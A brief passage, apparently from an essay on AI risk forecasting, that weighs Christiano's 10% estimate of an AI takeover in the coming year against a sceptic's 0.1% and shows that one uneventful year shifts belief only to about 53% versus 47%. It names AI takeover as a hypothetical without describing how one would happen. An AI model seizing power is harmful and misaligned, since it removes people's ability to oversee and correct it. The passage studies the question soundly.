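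Events may not soon show whether Christiano's audience was right to believe him. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to his estimate of a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the coming year and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the listener should favour the sceptic by only about 53% to 47%.
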